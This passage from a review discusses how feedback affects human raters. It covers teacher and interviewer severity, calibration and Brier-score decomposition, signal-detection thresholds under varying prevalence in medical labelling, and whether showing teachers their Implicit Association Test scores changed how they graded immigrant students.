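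The teachers' overall grades agreed better afterwards. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.58 to 0.83. The second set of pupils' benchmark grades varied somewhat more, which raises this correlation by itself, but probably not by that much. Exact agreement rose only from 36.0% to 39.5%.

Meanwhile, the standard deviation of the teachers' severities rose from 0.78 to 1.34 logits. The separation index, which compares the real spread in severity with the error in estimating it, rose from 2.4 to 3.5. The researchers concluded that the teachers had become more consistent but had moved further apart in severity.

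Their published averages suggest that part of this growth comes from the logit scale. In ordinary grades, the gap between the strictest and most generous teacher was 1.35 both times. Logits measure differences against the random scatter in the scores, so when scatter falls, the same gap in grades becomes a larger gap in logits. The training did not remove the severity differences, but they may have become easier to detect without becoming much larger for the pupils.

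The same averages can be compared with the benchmarks, which averaged 3.9 in June and 3.8 in September. The comparison is rough because the teachers' averages combine content and language scores, while the benchmarks are overall grades. The typical teacher's distance from the benchmark average fell from 0.59 to 0.43 of a grade, but four of the five teachers who started closest to it ended further away.

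| Teacher | Average in June, relative to benchmarks | Average in September, relative to benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.15 below | 0.40 below |
| 202 | 0.25 above | 0.80 above |
| 204 | 0.90 below | 0.65 above |
| 209 | 1.10 below | 0.45 below |

Teacher 209 improved as the programme intended. Teacher 204 seems to have overcorrected, going from one of the strictest in the group to one of the most generous. In June, Teacher 201 was close to the benchmarks but more generous than most colleagues, who were too strict. This teacher would therefore have looked lenient on the bar chart, and by September had become stricter and moved away from the benchmarks. Chance also played a part, since some teachers probably started close to the benchmarks by luck. The researchers acknowledge that teachers may have changed too much and that their design could not rule this out.

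### Comparison with colleagues over several years

Job interviewers face a similar task when they score applicants' spoken answers. Hartwell and Campion (2016), in *Getting on the Same Page*, followed 118 interviewers at a large organisation through more than 20,000 interviews over four and a half years. Once a year, managers emailed each interviewer that interviewer's own average rating, their colleagues' averages under code numbers, and the overall average. The interviewers had no true scores, so the group's average served as the target.

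The first report had a small effect. On a seven-point scale, a typical lenient interviewer's average fell by 0.08 points and a typical severe interviewer's rose by 0.03. Hartwell and Campion calculated that regression to the mean would have produced changes of about 0.05 and 0.01, so the feedback could account for only 0.03 and 0.02. They had no control group to check this against, and the interviewers also had 12 hours of training every year.

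Interviewers agreed more closely after the first report. The average difference between two interviewers' ratings of the same applicant fell from 0.22 to 0.19 points, and the correlation between their ratings rose from 0.85 to 0.89. The standard deviation of interviewers' averages dropped from 0.18 to 0.12 and was 0.13 after each of the next two reports, although the set of interviewers changed somewhat. The improvement therefore lasted at least while the reports continued, but later reports did not bring the averages any closer together.

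The interviewers' average rating, which served as the target, was itself falling by about 0.03 points per period. An interviewer who followed it would have become stricter without any evidence that the applicants were worse.

### Feedback on individual scores

If summaries leave raters unsure which scores to change, feedback on individual scores might help more. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* tested both kinds with 295 student teachers and experienced teachers in Germany. All marked the same ten student texts for overall quality, content, style and mechanics. After the first five texts, one group saw a bar chart of their average scores beside experts' averages. Another group saw a similar chart after each of those five texts, and a third got no feedback.

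Neither kind of feedback made the teachers more accurate on the last five texts. Teachers who got feedback after each text matched the experts on overall quality slightly less often than the other groups, but the researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this because other measures showed no such difference. The teachers still marked style much too strictly, so they had room to improve. Feedback made the task more interesting. Average interest was about 3.7 on a six-point scale with feedback and 3.4 without it.

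The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because the researchers had designed it to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. A summary of five texts also gives a much less reliable estimate of severity than a summary of 100, the number that Huang's raters marked before their feedback. The charts after each text avoided this problem, but they showed only how far the rater's score was from the experts' score, not why the experts had chosen a different one.

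In *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, Attali (2020) ran two experiments in which newly trained raters received immediate feedback on about a quarter of the responses they scored. The feedback explained the correct score, either in a written explanation or in a structured form listing the response's strengths and weaknesses. Both kinds made raters more accurate than no feedback, and the form worked at least as well as the written explanation.

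Explanations like these normally take too much expert time to provide every day. Attali's solution is to have a group of raters score and comment on selected responses during normal work, then use a summary of their judgments as feedback for everyone else. This makes item feedback practical, but if the first group shares an error, the other raters will be given it as the correct answer.

*Rater training*, a study of workplace ratings, found that repeated practice ratings improved people's accuracy relative to a rigorous control group, and that feedback on individual ratings increased the gain.

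### Why the results differ

These studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which feature made feedback work. Their results disagree partly because the researchers measured success differently. Huang and Chen measured severity and misfit, and Hartwell and Campion measured how closely interviewers matched each other. The German experiment compared scores with expert judgments, which is a harder test because a rater can reach the right average while giving many wrong scores.

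The choice of target, whether a group average or expert scores, matters for the same reason. Feedback based on a group average can only make raters more like the group. That helps if the main problem is that applicants' results depend on who rates them, and Hartwell and Campion's simulations showed that severity differences can change who gets hired even when they leave the validity of the ratings unchanged. Expert scores are a better target for improving accuracy, but raters who see both may pay more attention to their colleagues' scores. *Rating & reflecting*, a study of teachers who discussed their feedback in small groups, found that relative severity was central to those discussions. Expert scores also contain error. In the scoring project that supplied the German texts, two trained experts gave the same overall score only 52% of the time, but the researchers chose texts on which both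 had agreed.

Inexperienced raters probably have more to gain from feedback. Huang's and Attali's raters were new, while the interviewers, who changed very little, had spent decades in their organisation. But the interviewers' averages were already close together, so they had little to correct whatever their experience. The German experiment included student teachers and experienced teachers, and found no benefit from feedback even after accounting for experience.

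Repetition seems to help more when each round teaches the rater something new. Huang's second round reduced misfit, but later reports did not bring the interviewers closer together. *Feedback on teachers' text assessment* notes that raters became more accurate in longer training programmes, which compared their scores with expert judgments more than 50 times. In one of these programmes, by Choi and Wolfe, raters improved more if they also discussed the feedback with a mentor. The programmes usually had no group that practised without feedback, so some of the gains may come from practice.

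The effect of delay is harder to assess. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites Knoch (2011) for the advice to give feedback immediately after rating, when raters presumably still remember their reasons. Attali's results fit this advice, but the German teachers also received immediate feedback and did not improve. The interviewers received reports on ratings they had finished five months earlier, yet their average ratings still moved closer together. Promptness may matter more for feedback on a particular essay, which the rater has to remember, than for a summary of general severity.

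## Feedback on confidence and on the threshold for saying yes

A report on a rater's confidence already includes a target, the share of their labels that were right, while a report on severity needs expert scores or a group average to provide one. But the employer needs known answers to calculate the share of right labels, and the rater can correct their confidence without correcting any labels.

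Raters who answer yes or no also have a threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they say yes. Feedback can move this threshold, and that does change labels, though not always for the better.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score grades probability judgments. If f is the stated probability of an event, and d is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = average of (f − d)²

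Lower scores are better. Perfect judgments score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a rater is 90% sure of every label, and 70% of the labels are right. Each right label scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The average is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if the rater had said 50% every time. If the rater's confidence drops to 70%, the average improves to 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, although no label has changed.

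The score breaks down into three terms:

Brier score = b(1 − b) + average of (f − b_f)² − average of (b_f − b)²

- b is how often the event happens overall, and b_f is how often it happens when the stated probability is f.
- b(1 − b) is variability, which depends only on how common the event is.
- The average of (f − b_f)² is calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and results.
- The average of (b_f − b)² is discrimination, which measures how well the judgments separate cases where the event happens from cases where it doesn't. It lowers the score, so more is better.

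For the rater in the example, variability is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, and calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04. Discrimination is zero because the rater is equally sure of every label. Better calibration can remove at most the 0.04. To score below 0.21 with the same labels, the rater has to know which ones are doubtful. If the rater were 90% sure of half the labels and 50% sure of the rest, and right at exactly those rates, discrimination would be 0.04 and the score would be 0.17.

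Raters can also give the probability of an outside event, such as a newborn being male. A doctor who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. A calibrated doctor who says 75% for some babies and 25% for the others does discriminate between boys and girls. But this doctor is always 75% sure of being right, so the doctor's confidence doesn't discriminate between right and wrong answers.

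### What a report on confidence changed

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, tested whether feedback on confidence also improves discrimination. They showed 84 students 100 slides of artworks, half hard and half easy. For each slide, the students gave the probability that the work came from the later of two periods. About a third of the students, chosen at random, then received performance feedback in the form of a graph comparing their stated probabilities with their results, plus a few minutes of personal advice. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on how to recognise each period, and the rest got no feedback. All the students then judged 100 new slides.

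| | Calibration graph | Art lecture | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Correct, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Discrimination, hard slides | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4.2 → −2.2 | 4.1 → 11.2 | 4.9 → 2.3 |
| Correct, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |

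The graph and advice reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination. Only the lecture did that, and it did not reduce overconfidence. On the easy slides it increased overconfidence, because the students' accuracy rose by 7 points and their confidence by 14. Stone and Opel suggest that the lecture presented each period's features as firm rules, so students overestimated how much they had learned. The results resemble those of the baseball experiments, where people needed information about the task to predict better.

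Some of these effects are less certain than they look in the table. The graph's advantage over no feedback was barely statistically significant on hard slides and not significant on easy ones. The graph also did not improve the Brier score significantly more than no feedback did, while the lecture did so on hard slides.

Students who saw their graphs became less overconfident mainly by avoiding answers of 0% and 100%. Most of their later answers were between 30% and 70%, and at any given level of confidence they were only slightly better calibrated than the other groups. The experimenters had advised them to avoid extreme answers where appropriate, so the advice may have reduced their overconfidence as much as the graph did. Avoiding extreme answers also left them slightly underconfident on easy slides.

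Other experiments also found quick gains in calibration. In a 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people answered 200 general knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, then discussed their calibration. Most of the improvement came right after the first session. In Benson and Önkal's *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), people made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration improved it in a single step, between the second and third sessions. Feedback on discrimination had little more effect than telling people the outcomes, which had hardly any. Forecasters can see from a low discrimination score that they are failing to separate the cases, but they can't learn from it what to look for.

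There are exceptions. In an experiment on stock-price forecasts, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that a report combining an overall accuracy score with calibration details improved forecasters' skill as well as their calibration. But calibration improved in all the feedback groups, including people who learned only the outcomes, so something other than the detailed report could have helped. Sharp, Cutler and Penrod (1988) found that personal feedback improved discrimination but not calibration. Stone and Opel think this result may be an artefact, because people who spread their answers over more confidence levels can get a higher discrimination score without knowing any more.

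### Training in forecasting tournaments

Laboratory sessions are short, so they can't show whether better calibration lasts. A US government forecasting tournament provides a longer test. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years, on questions such as who would win an election. The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in online teams, with or without an hour of training. The training covered reasoning about probabilities, warned against overconfidence, and included a quiz in which people stated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

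Among people working alone, average overconfidence was 4.3 points without training and 2.0 with it. The outcome they rated most likely came true 60.7% of the time without training and 61.5% with it, so training changed their confidence more than their accuracy. In teams, overconfidence was 2.8 points without training and 0.7 with it, but that difference was not statistically significant. The benefit of training did not fade measurably over the forecasting year.

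All the forecasters could see their Brier scores, which the researchers updated as questions closed. Yet people with three years of experience were about as well calibrated as people with one. This may be because a Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so a forecaster with a poor score can't tell whether to be less confident or to learn more about the subject. Even in this well-calibrated group, forecasts made with 100% confidence came true only 84% of the time, while those made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time.

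Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the tournament for four years and found that training improved Brier scores by 6% to 12%. In the first year, the average was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with it, on a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2. But the training mostly taught general methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened, and included only a little personal feedback. These results are therefore better evidence for training than for showing people their own patterns.

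### Misjudgments that feedback did not correct

Overconfidence is easy to correct if a person is too sure of nearly everything, because they can lower all their confidence ratings. Confidence that responds to the wrong features of each item is harder to correct. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf, 2026) examines two such errors in people's predictions of their own memory. People expect to remember words in large print better than words in small print, although print size makes little or no difference. They also tend to ignore the benefit of studying a word twice.

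In the first of four experiments, 160 students went through three rounds of studying 40 words, predicting how likely they were to recall each one, and taking a test. The words appeared in 18-point or 48-point type, and the students knew which ones they would see twice. After each round, one group saw which words they had recalled, sorted by print size and number of viewings. Another group saw the same list with their own predictions beside each word. A third saw how well earlier participants had done, and a fourth got no feedback.

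None of this feedback corrected either error. In the third experiment, the researchers added an explanation of the illusions, including why large words may feel easier to learn. The explanation partly corrected the neglect of repeated study, but the fourth experiment did not reproduce the effect. In three of the experiments, the influence of print size shrank over the rounds whether or not people received feedback, so the feedback would have seemed to work if there had been no comparison groups.

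With about 40 students per group, the first experiment could have missed a small effect. But the students saw their predictions and results side by side, sorted by the features that misled them, which is more than most raters would get. Navarro-Báez and colleagues cite earlier studies in which feedback on test results improved people's predictions for a whole category of words but not for single words. People may accept that print size doesn't matter and still feel surer about a word in large print. A rater who feels surer when the preferred answer is long may have a similar problem.

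General misjudgments of one's own ability can also shrink without feedback. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants' average underconfidence fell from 14.5 points before the task to 6.3 after it, and the drop was significant even among those who received no feedback.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory makes a similar distinction for yes-or-no labels. It separates sensitivity, the ability to tell positive items from negative ones, from the criterion, the threshold for saying yes. A hit is a yes to a positive item, and a miss is a no to one. A false alarm is a yes to a negative item. If H is the share of positive items that get a yes, and F is the share of negative items that get a yes, then

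d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here d′ is sensitivity, c is the criterion, and z converts a percentage into its position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The rater leans toward no when c is positive and toward yes when it is negative.

A rater with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If this rater becomes stricter and c rises to 0.5 while d′ stays at 2, hits fall to 69% and false alarms to 7%. On 1,000 images, 200 of them positive, the neutral rater makes 32 misses and 128 false alarms, or 160 errors. The stricter rater makes 62 misses and 56 false alarms, or 118 errors. The stricter rater is more accurate overall but misses almost twice as many positive cases, which makes the stricter threshold a bad choice if the positives are cancers. When half the images are positive, the stricter rater also makes more errors in total,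 190 instead of 160.

A threshold can therefore be right for one set of cases and wrong for another. Raters who learn that they say yes less often than their colleagues can't tell whether they should change unless they also know how common positive cases are and which errors are worse.

Feedback seems to change the criterion more easily than sensitivity. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* reports two experiments with 518 adults, about half of whom learned after every trial whether they had been right. This feedback reduced their bias toward one response and improved the calibration of their confidence. It did not improve their sensitivity, even after seven days of training, or their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

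### How the mix of cases moves the threshold

People usually miss a larger share of positive cases when those cases are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. Feedback contributes to it. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, collected 311,842 judgments from 803 users of DiagnosUs, a medical labelling app where people compete for prizes. The users judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. In each block of 80 images, either 20% or 50% were melanomas, and users either learned after each image whether they were right or got no feedback. They could do up to four blocks a day for six days.

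With feedback, users set a stricter threshold for saying yes when melanomas were rare. The change carried over to their next block, whatever its mix of cases. Users were stricter than usual after a feedback block with 20% melanomas and more willing to say yes after one with 50%. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block. Sensitivity hardly changed in any condition.

The feedback was accurate, so Wolfe's explanation depends on which errors people heard about. In the example above with 200 positives in 1,000 images, 128 of the neutral rater's 160 errors are false alarms. A rater who reacts to those errors will say yes less often. A summary such as "80% of your errors were false alarms" could have the same effect, even on a rater who started with a neutral threshold.

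The carry-over showed no sign of fading during the second block or with longer gaps between blocks, some of which lasted days. But about half of the second blocks started within 15 minutes of the first, and only 16% started a day or more later, so only a small share of the data tests whether the effect lasts for days. Users also chose how many blocks to do. Medical students were more accurate than the other users, but the mix of cases seemed to shift both groups' thresholds in the same way.

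Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found a similar carry-over in a smaller online experiment. Novices judged whether images showed blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukemia. Twelve of them first worked with feedback while the share of blasts dropped from 50% to 20%. When the feedback stopped and the share went back to 50%, they kept their strict threshold, with a c of about 0.9, over the next 120 images. Experts in a second experiment also became stricter when blasts were rare and they received feedback, though less so than novices.

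Feedback does not remove every influence of earlier cases. *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments* reports that people's ratings of a skin lesion shifted toward the previous lesion even though they received feedback throughout. The experiment can't show whether the shift would have been larger without feedback.

### Rare cases, probability answers and recalibration

If feedback moves the threshold, an employer could choose the feedback items to move it in a useful direction. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 290 workers on DiagnosUs, who looked for blast cells. A third of the images came with feedback, and the workers' results on these determined their prizes. The rest were the images to be labelled. The researchers varied the share of blasts among the feedback images (20% or 50%) and the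 form of the answers (yes or no, or a probability), with a separate group of workers for each combination. In every group, 20% of the images to be labelled were blasts.

When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, individual workers missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. When 50% were blasts, they missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates closer together. Their threshold for calling a cell a blast changed, but this doesn't show that they became better at telling the cells apart.

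Asking several workers about each image helps only if most of them are usually right. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students knew that only 10% of the images were blasts. Individual students missed 51% of the blasts, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. If three independent raters each have a 45% chance of catching a blast, their majority vote has about a 43% chance (p³ + 3p²(1 − p), with p = 0.45).

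Probability answers contain more information than votes, because a worker who says 45% counts for more than one who says 5%. With 20% blasts in the feedback, averaging nine workers' probabilities produced far fewer misses than combining nine yes-or-no answers. Probabilities also allow the employer to correct the answers afterwards, which the researchers did with this formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

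Here p is the stated probability and f the corrected one. α makes answers more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. If α is 1 and β is 1, an answer of 30% becomes 54% and crosses the threshold for "blast", while 5% becomes only 13%. The researchers estimated α and β from the feedback images, where they knew the right answers. They did this separately for each worker, then again for the averages of nine corrected answers.

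| Labels, with 20% blasts in the feedback | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One worker, corrected | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine workers, yes-or-no answers | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine workers, corrected one by one | about 55% | below 3% |
| Nine workers, corrected one by one and then as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each worker separately made misses much more common. Epping and colleagues blame the small number of feedback images per worker. A worker who did the minimum of 200 images saw only about 67 with feedback, about 13 of them blasts. But calibration itself may account for part of the increase. When only 20% of cells are blasts, a worker who can't distinguish them very well from other cells should rarely be more than 50% sure that a cell is a blast. The correction probably reduced total errors a little. The error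 rates imply 15 to 20 errors per 100 images without correction and about 14 with it.

The averages of these corrected answers were still far too low. In one set of labels, about 75% of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts. This probably happened because several workers who each lean moderately toward "blast" provide stronger evidence together than any one of them alone, and averaging ignores that. The group correction raised these averages, so many of the missed blasts crossed 50%. The researchers applied it only to answers they had already corrected worker by worker, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would work on the original probabilities.

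The researchers then trained image-recognition models on each set of labels and tested them on images they had not seen in training. The models' errors broadly followed those in the labels. Models trained on yes-or-no labels from the 20% feedback condition missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% missed in the labels. In that condition, models trained on the group-corrected labels missed the fewest blasts. All the models were less well calibrated than the labels they were trained on, so correcting the labels does not guarantee that a model's confidence will be reliable.

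These results cover one task, and the reported margins of error are probably too small because the researchers drew 100 sets of labels from the same workers. This shows how much the results vary between draws, but not how much they would vary with other workers.

### Which errors confidence feedback can repair

Confidence feedback works best on raters who are too sure of nearly everything, and they can correct this quickly. An employer with enough known answers could also adjust their confidence ratings by formula without telling them. Either correction may leave the labels unchanged, so that if 30 out of 100 were wrong before, the same 30 are still wrong.

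Better confidence ratings can help an employer find those errors, but only if the rater also has some discrimination. If a rater is 90% sure of half the labels and 50% sure of the rest, and is right at those rates, the less confident half contains 25 of the 30 errors. A second reader who checks only that half will see most of them. If the rater is 70% sure of everything, checking half the labels will turn up only about 15. Confidence feedback would make that single figure accurate, but no more useful for choosing which labels to check. To improve discrimination, raters usually need to learn more about the task.

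Feedback can also correct a threshold that is too strict or too lenient, if the employer knows how common positive cases are and which errors matter more. The mix of cases used for feedback needs as much care as the wording of any report. Errors tied to particular features of an item, such as print size, are much harder to correct this way, even when people see their judgments and results side by side.

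A confidence report also needs enough labels to make its figures reliable. If 35 of 50 labels are right, the standard error of that 70% is about 6.5 points, so a 20-point gap between accuracy and stated confidence is unlikely to be chance. A graph with a separate point for each confidence level is much less reliable. If 100 answers were spread evenly over the 11 levels of Stone and Opel's scale, each point would be based on about nine answers and have a standard error of about 15 points. Where no answer key exists, as with much preference data, an employer can show how confident the rater was but not how confident they should have been.

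## Feedback on bias toward groups of people

If a rater flags 30% of the posts in one dialect as toxic and 20% in another, a gap of zero is the right target only if toxic posts are equally common in both dialects. Researchers can make zero the right target by showing raters the same items under different names or photographs, since those changes should make no difference to the labels.

Some organisations measure bias with a psychological test instead of looking at people's decisions. A test score isn't strictly pattern feedback, because it doesn't summarise anyone's past labels, but some of the best evidence on what people do after learning that they may be biased comes from such tests.

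### The Implicit Association Test

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories. *Revealing Stereotypes* (Alesina, Carlana and colleagues, 2024) adapted it for Italian middle-school teachers. A first name or an adjective appeared on a screen, and the teacher sorted it to the left or right as fast as possible. In some rounds, Italian names such as Francesca shared a side with good qualities ("intelligent", "studious"), and immigrant names such as Fatima with bad ones ("lazy"). In other rounds, immigrant names shared a side with the good qualities. Teachers who associate immigrants with bad qualities should be slower in those rounds.

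The standard scoring method comes down to this:

D = (t_good − t_bad) / s

- t_good is the average response time when immigrant names share a side with good qualities.
- t_bad is the average response time when they share a side with bad qualities.
- s is the standard deviation of the person's response times, which keeps slow people from getting high scores just because all their times are long.

A teacher who averages 900 milliseconds in the first case and 780 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.4. By convention, a score below 0.15 means no association, 0.15 to 0.35 a slight one, 0.35 to 0.60 a moderate one, and anything higher a strong one. Negative scores mean the person associates immigrants with good qualities.

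A single score is unreliable. The teachers in Alesina and colleagues' first experiment took two versions in a row, one with male names and one with female names, and their two scores had a correlation of only 0.28. If both versions average 0.48, which was the overall average, a teacher who scores 0.80 on one should score about 0.57 on the other (0.48 + 0.28 × 0.32), changing the result from "strong" to "moderate". The researchers point out that 76% of teachers received a consistent message from the two versions, but since most teachers scored as biased, many would have received consistent messages by chance.

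### How well the scores predict behaviour

Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, pooled 184 samples and found an average correlation of 0.27 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgments or physical reactions. Self-reported attitudes correlated at 0.36 with these outcomes, but predicted them less well on socially sensitive topics. At a correlation of 0.27, someone whose IAT score is one standard deviation above average has about a 61% chance of showing more bias than average in their behaviour, compared with 50% for someone with an average score. That may be useful for research on large groups, but it's weak grounds for telling one person how they treat others. *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence* reanalysed two influential studies and found that IAT scores did not predict individuals' behaviour.

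Later research has narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (2025), a review of 1,108 studies, found that implicit attitudes (which tests like the IAT try to measure) and openly stated attitudes each had a small, separate effect on behaviour. Stated attitudes had the larger effect, and results varied widely between studies.

Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, brought together researchers who disagreed about indirect tests of racial attitudes. They studied discrimination by 2,114 white Americans in laboratory tasks. People's statements about their racial attitudes explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect tests explained about another 2.5%. The researchers say that both optimists and pessimists about the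 tests could find support in these results.

*Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's site Replication Index, objects that the researchers' statistical model depends on strong assumptions, including that implicit and explicit attitudes are separate. Schimmack argues that much of the variation in IAT scores is measurement error, and that scores and stated attitudes about race closely match once this error is corrected for. If he is right, few people's scores could reveal anything true about them that they couldn't already have reported.

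### A test score and a gap in decisions

Alesina and colleagues compared teachers' IAT scores with the year-end grades they had given in earlier years, on a scale from 3 to 10. They also had students' results on a standardised test that was marked without names. Among students with the same test results, immigrants' grades were about 0.10 points lower than natives'. The estimated gap was 0.06 points for teachers with an IAT score of 0 and 0.14 for those with a score of 1, but this difference was not statistically significant. The relationship between IAT scores and the grading gap was stronger for high-achieving students, though still uncertain. A teacher's IAT score therefore might not show whether that teacher grades immigrants fairly.

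Teachers also can't use a score to work out how much to adjust their grading, because nobody can convert a "moderate association" of 0.5 into grade points. They could work it out from a gap in their own decisions, such as "you grade immigrants 0.2 points lower than natives with the same test results".

Measuring one person's gap takes many decisions. Each Italian teacher had only a limited number of immigrant students, and the gaps of individual teachers were so noisy that they had no clear relationship with IAT scores. The relationship became significant only after the researchers pulled unreliable gaps toward the average. Labelling produces more data than school grading, but if a rater flags about half the posts in each of two dialects, an employer still needs about 200 labels per dialect to get the standard error of the gap down to 5 percentage points.

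### Teachers who saw their scores before grading

Alesina and colleagues' first experiment involved 533 maths and literature teachers at 65 schools in northern Italy. All took the IAT, and about 80% accepted an offer to see their results. Teachers in a random half of the schools received their results by email in January 2017, shortly before they gave end-of-semester grades. Teachers in the other schools received them within two weeks after grading. The email included the scores, their verbal labels and a note that the test "reveals implicit attitudes and not behaviors".

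The grades came from official records, and teachers didn't know that the researchers would see them. This makes it less likely that teachers changed their grading to please the researchers. They also had room to change it, because a semester grade is normally the average of earlier marks, which the teacher can round up or down.

In the schools where teachers saw their scores late, immigrants' grades averaged 0.70 points lower than natives'. Early disclosure narrowed this gap by 0.35 points, or 0.27 standard deviations, raising immigrants' grades by about 0.2 points and lowering natives' by about 0.15. The average grade across all students fell by about 0.08 points because more than four in five students were natives. Immigrants' failure rate was 22% where teachers saw their scores late and about 6 percentage points lower with early disclosure. Natives' failure rate did not change detectably.

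The random assignment makes this good evidence that the emails changed grades. The study doesn't show that the grades became more accurate, because students took no standardised test that semester. Some of the 0.70-point gap may have reflected real differences in schoolwork, for example because some students were still learning Italian.

Teachers may also have overcorrected, since the reduction of 0.35 points is more than three times the 0.10-point year-end gap between students with equal test results. Alesina and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because teachers fail many more students in the first semester, when failing is only a warning. When they converted the grades to their year-end equivalents, the reduction was 0.23 points, still more than twice the gap. But they think stereotypes probably lowered immigrants' grades more in the first semester, so the bias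 to correct may have been larger than the year-end gap.

The lower grades for natives are harder to defend as a correction. In the earlier data, teachers with high and low IAT scores gave natives about the same grades, so there was little sign that stereotypes had raised them. Alesina and colleagues suggest that teachers grade students relative to the rest of the class, and that the email encouraged this by comparing the two groups.

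In an earlier version of the paper, Alesina, Carlana and colleagues (2018) reported that maths teachers with stronger stereotypes gave immigrants lower grades, but literature teachers' stereotypes were unrelated to their grading. Yet teachers in general raised immigrants' grades after seeing their own stereotype scores. The researchers warned that showing people their scores may affect those who weren't acting on their stereotypes.

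The response also depended on teachers' stated views. Early disclosure narrowed the gap by about 0.53 points among teachers who had agreed that immigrants and natives should have equal access to jobs, and had no detectable effect among the rest. The researchers attribute this to greater surprise among teachers who thought of themselves as unbiased. These teachers may also have cared more about treating immigrants equally. The experiment covers only one round of grading, because the comparison group had received its scores too by mid-February.

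### A personal score compared with a general message

The emails gave teachers their own scores, but they also raised the subject of bias against immigrants just before grading, so a general message might have worked as well. To test this, Alesina and colleagues ran a second experiment online with different teachers. All received a message explaining that everyone has biases and that these can harm students. A random half also received their own IAT scores. About three weeks later, 146 teachers each graded ten short answers, four under immigrant names and six under Italian names.

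The researchers assigned the names at random, so this experiment has the target that the first one lacked. A teacher who ignores the names should have an average gap of zero between answers of the same quality.

The personal score made almost no difference to the average gap, changing it by 0.02 points in immigrants' favour. The margin of error was about 0.24 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. But the average also combined opposite effects on different teachers. If S is a teacher's IAT score, the researchers' estimates imply these gaps, where a positive number favours immigrants:

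General message only: gap = 0.42 − 0.43 × S

General message plus own score: gap = −0.16 + 0.42 × S

| Teacher's IAT score | General message only | General message plus own score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no association) | +0.42 | −0.16 |
| 0.35 (start of "moderate") | +0.27 | −0.01 |
| 0.70 (the average) | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| 1.0 | −0.01 | +0.26 |

Teachers with a score of zero favoured immigrants by 0.42 points if they received only the general message that everyone is biased. They couldn't know whether they were an exception, so they may have corrected for a bias they didn't have. Those who also saw their own score learned that the test had found no such association, and apparently saw no need to correct. Their gap of −0.16 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

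Teachers with high scores moved the other way. At a score of 1, those who saw only the general message treated the two groups almost equally, while those who also saw their score favoured immigrants by 0.26 points. Alesina and colleagues conclude that personal feedback works better than a general message for teachers with strong stereotypes, because it raises the grades they give immigrants. If the standard is equal grades for equal answers, however, the estimates support the opposite conclusion, because seeing a personal score brings the gap closer to zero for teachers with below-average scores and moves it further from zero for those with above-average scores.

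This reading depends on straight lines fitted to a small sample. Only about 28 of the 146 teachers scored below 0.35, so the estimate for a score of zero rests on few people. Simply splitting the teachers at 0.35 gives a similar result, though. Below 0.35, the gap was +0.40 for teachers who saw only the general message and −0.08 for those who also saw their personal score. Above it, the gaps were +0.04 and +0.18. Every group received a message, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of feedback was better than none.

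Surprise may explain part of the response. After taking the test, teachers guessed their own results, and about 80% expected less bias than they scored. These were mainly the teachers who shifted their grades in favor of immigrants after learning their scores. But 94% of the teachers with moderate or strong scores had underestimated their bias, so the researchers could not separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a bad result.

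### Basketball referees after a published study

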